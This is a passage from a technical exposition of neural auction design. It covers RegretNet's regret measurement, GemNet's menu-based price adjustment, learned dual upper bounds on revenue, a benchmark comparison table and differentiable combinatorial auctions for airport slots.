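RegretNet's revenue can therefore exceed the most that a truthful auction can earn. It can also fall below that optimum, because training can stop too early. Both errors occur in a problem that Yao solved exactly, where each buyer's value for each of two items is 3 with 30 percent probability and a higher number b otherwise. For two buyers and b = 7, the best truthful auction earns 12.740, and Jiang and colleagues report 12.805 for RegretNet. For b = 3.5, the optimum is 6.722 and RegretNet earns only 6.680, even though buyers could still gain by lying.

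Measured regret can be too low because the search for lies may miss the most profitable one. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* explains that it can't be too high if the search includes the honest report. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that an auction can look truthful in training and fail against a stronger search. An average can also hide large individual gains, since an average regret of 0.001 still allows regret of 0.01 or more in up to a tenth of cases.

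### GemNet

*GEMNET* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) uses menus. For each buyer, one network produces a list of lotteries over items and another produces the lotteries' prices. Both networks take only the other buyers' reports as input, and every menu also includes the option of receiving nothing and paying nothing. If each buyer could always have their favourite option from their menu, the auction would be truthful by the menu principle. A large enough network could also come arbitrarily close to the best truthful auction, which is not true of affine maximizers.

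During training, the computer subtracts a penalty from revenue whenever the buyers' choices together exceed the supply. This makes such conflicts rare but does not eliminate them. Scaling down the winning probabilities in a conflict would give buyers a reason to lie, as the coin toss does in the section on outcome separability. GemNet instead changes the prices after training, before buyers report their values.

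A single photograph shows how. Suppose the networks have learned to charge each buyer the larger of 1/2 and 99 percent of the other buyer's report. The computer lists possible reports at intervals of 0.01 and first fixes buyer 2's report at, say, 0.80. Buyer 1's price is then 0.792. For each possible value of buyer 1, the computer works out what buyer 2 would choose:

| Buyer 1's value | Buyer 2's price | Buyer 2's choice | Is the photograph free for buyer 1? |
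|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.782 | Buy | No |
| 0.80 | 0.792 | Buy | No |
| 0.81 | 0.802 | Refuse | Yes |
| 0.82 | 0.812 | Refuse | Yes |

At a price of 0.792, buyer 1 would also buy with a value of 0.80, which causes a conflict. Raising buyer 1's price to between 0.80 and 0.81 removes the conflict. The computer repeats this for every possible report by buyer 2. It only has to adjust one buyer's menus when there are two buyers, but with more it goes through the buyers in turn and takes earlier adjustments into account.

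When menus have hundreds of items, the computer finds the new prices with a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The program minimizes the total price change while ensuring that, for every listed value, some still-available item is better for the buyer than every unavailable one. A solution always exists, because the computer can raise the price of every item except "nothing" until the buyer prefers "nothing".

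Real reports fall between the listed ones, so GemNet uses the price changes from the nearest listed report. Wang and colleagues limit how fast the networks' outputs can change with the reports, and use this limit to calculate two safety margins. One keeps a small part of the supply in reserve, and the other requires a buyer's best item to beat the alternatives by a minimum amount. They prove that with these margins, the buyers' choices are compatible for all reports, so the auction is exactly truthful.

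The price of this guarantee is computing time. In the test problem with 100 levels per value, the basic method requires 10,000 programs with an average of 3.6 million conditions each. At 9,771 seconds per program, they would take about three years one after another. Shortcuts reduce this to 3,527 programs of about one second each, or roughly an hour:

- The computer skips reports by the other buyer that cause no conflict.
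- It keeps most of the choices that already work.
- It only raises prices, so it can ignore items that were too expensive to begin with.
- It uses fewer listed values where the networks change slowly.

These shortcuts work only because the trained menus are already almost compatible. The number of programs still grows exponentially with the number of buyers and items, although Wang and colleagues report results for up to eight buyers and 10 items.

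GemNet requires quasi-linear utility because, in its programs, a price increase lowers every type's utility by the same amount. It also assumes that valuations are linear in the winning probabilities, and it covers buyers who add up their values for the items or want only one item.

### A learned upper limit on revenue

A truthful auction's revenue is a lower bound on the optimal revenue, but it doesn't show how much more a better auction might earn. Jiang and colleagues find an upper bound through the dual of the linear program.

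The dual assigns a non-negative number λ_i(s → t_i) to each condition that type s of buyer i must not gain by claiming to be type t_i. We can picture these numbers as amounts of sand, for a fixed combination of the other buyers' reports. Each type starts with an amount equal to its probability. It must pass on everything it has or receives, either to a type it could pretend to be or to an exit that represents staying out. Any balanced plan of this kind gives every type a virtual value for each item j:

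Φ_ij(t) = t_ij − (1/f(t))·Σ_s λ_i(s → t_i)·(s_j − t_ij),

where f(t) is the probability of t. No truthful and individually rational auction can earn more than

E[Σ_j max(0, Φ_1j(t), ..., Φ_nj(t))].

In the example with values of 6 and 4 dollars, if the higher type sends all its sand straight to the exit, the virtual values equal the real ones and the limit is 3/4 · 6 + 1/4 · 4 = 5.50. If the higher type passes its sand to the lower one, the lower type's virtual value falls to 4 − (6 − 4) = 2, and the limit becomes 3/4 · 6 + 1/4 · 2 = 5. A dominant-strategy auction reaches this limit and is therefore optimal. It gives the photograph to the bidder with the higher report, breaking ties by a coin toss, and the winner pays 4 dollars if both report 4, 5 if the reports differ, and 6 if both report 6.

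With 50 levels per value, each buyer in the test problem has 2,500 types, and the computer can't store a separate plan for each of the other buyer's types. Jiang and colleagues instead train a network that takes the other buyer's type and returns the share of its sand that each of this buyer's types passes to every other type and to the exit. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the amounts. Every plan found this way is balanced, so even a badly trained network gives a valid limit, though it may be loose.

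The computer rounds each value up to the next level so that there are finitely many types, but this overstates what buyers are willing to pay. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for uniform values, subtracting the rounding from each virtual value still gives a valid limit. In the test problem with 50 levels, this correction lowers the limit from 0.908 to 0.892.

GemNet's reported revenue in this problem is 0.876, so its auction is within 1.8 percent of the optimum. With three buyers, it earns 1.079, which is 3.7 percent below the upper limit of 1.120. Much of the remaining gap may come from the rounding rather than GemNet. For one buyer and two uniform goods, where the optimum is 0.549, the method used to compute the limit gave 0.558 with 50 levels and 0.552 with 200.

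The method assumes quasi-linear utility, additive values and types that are independent across buyers. For non-uniform distributions, the correction has a different form and is too imprecise to be useful when the levels are coarse. Calculating the final limit also requires going through the whole grid of types, so the method is still impractical for large numbers of buyers or items.

### The test problem compared

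The figures for two buyers and two uniform items come from several papers.

| Auction | Revenue | Exactly truthful? |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction for each item | 0.667 | Yes |
| Myerson's auction for each item | 0.833 | Yes |
| Myerson's auction for the pair | 0.839 | Yes |
| AMenuNet, as tested by Wang and colleagues | 0.863 | Yes |
| Affine maximizer with a learned list | 0.868 | Yes |
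| GemNet | 0.878 | Yes |
| RegretNet, original version | 0.878 | No |
| RegretNet or its successor RegretFormer, whichever earned more | 0.908 | No |
| Certified upper limit | 0.892 | – |

The revenue of 0.908 is more than any truthful auction can earn, although Wang and colleagues measured a regret of only about 0.0005. The search for profitable lies may have missed some, in which case the true regret is higher. But even a small true regret can allow a larger increase in revenue, because small violations of truthfulness between similar types can add up along a chain of types.

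Affine maximizers lose little revenue here. Curry and colleagues quote 0.871 for a simple family of them from 2012, whose best settings for two items are known. Their own best run from a good starting list earned 0.872. Part of AMenuNet's shortfall against GemNet therefore comes from training rather than from the limits of affine maximizers. Separate Myerson auctions already earn 93 percent of the upper limit, so other methods have little room to improve on them.

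The differences are larger with three buyers and five items, where GemNet's reported revenue is 3.124 and AMenuNet's is 2.801. GemNet's figure needs confirmation because it implies that a seller with 10 items could run the auction on two groups of five and earn 6.25. That is more than the highest figure Duan and colleagues give for three buyers and 10 items, which is 5.919 and comes from a method that is only approximately truthful. No certified limit on revenue exists for problems of this size.

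### When buyers value combinations

In a combinatorial auction, buyers can bid on bundles, and a bundle may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. An airline, for instance, has little use for a landing slot without a matching take-off slot. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) extends RegretNet's approach to such auctions. A buyer's type lists a value for every bundle, so valuations are bilinear, and utility is quasi-linear.

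Their networks give buyer i a share z_iS of each bundle S. By design, the shares of all bundles containing a given item add up to at most 1, as do the shares of all bundles going to a given buyer. Limits of this kind guarantee that a lottery with these shares as its probabilities exists when items are allocated separately, but not when they are allocated in bundles.

Suppose three buyers want the bundles {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, and the network gives each buyer a share of one half. The shares of each item then add up to exactly 1. But any two of the bundles have an item in common, so the seller can sell only one of the three. The buyers' probabilities of getting their bundles therefore cannot add up to more than 1, whereas these shares add up to 1.5.

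Pham and colleagues therefore convert the shares into an approximate lottery over real allocations, adding one allocation at a time. They measure low regret for the version with shares, but point out that this does not guarantee low regret for the lottery. Buyers might gain more by lying in the lottery, which is the auction the seller actually runs.

In a case study of airport slots in Washington, their mechanism had an expected revenue 180 percent higher than VCG's, and in artificial test problems the advantage was up to 73.5 percent. But VCG is a weak standard for revenue, since reserve prices alone raise its revenue by 25 percent in the problem with two uniform items. The networks can also balance revenue against the total value to the airlines or a more equal division of the gains, which regulators may care about more than revenue.
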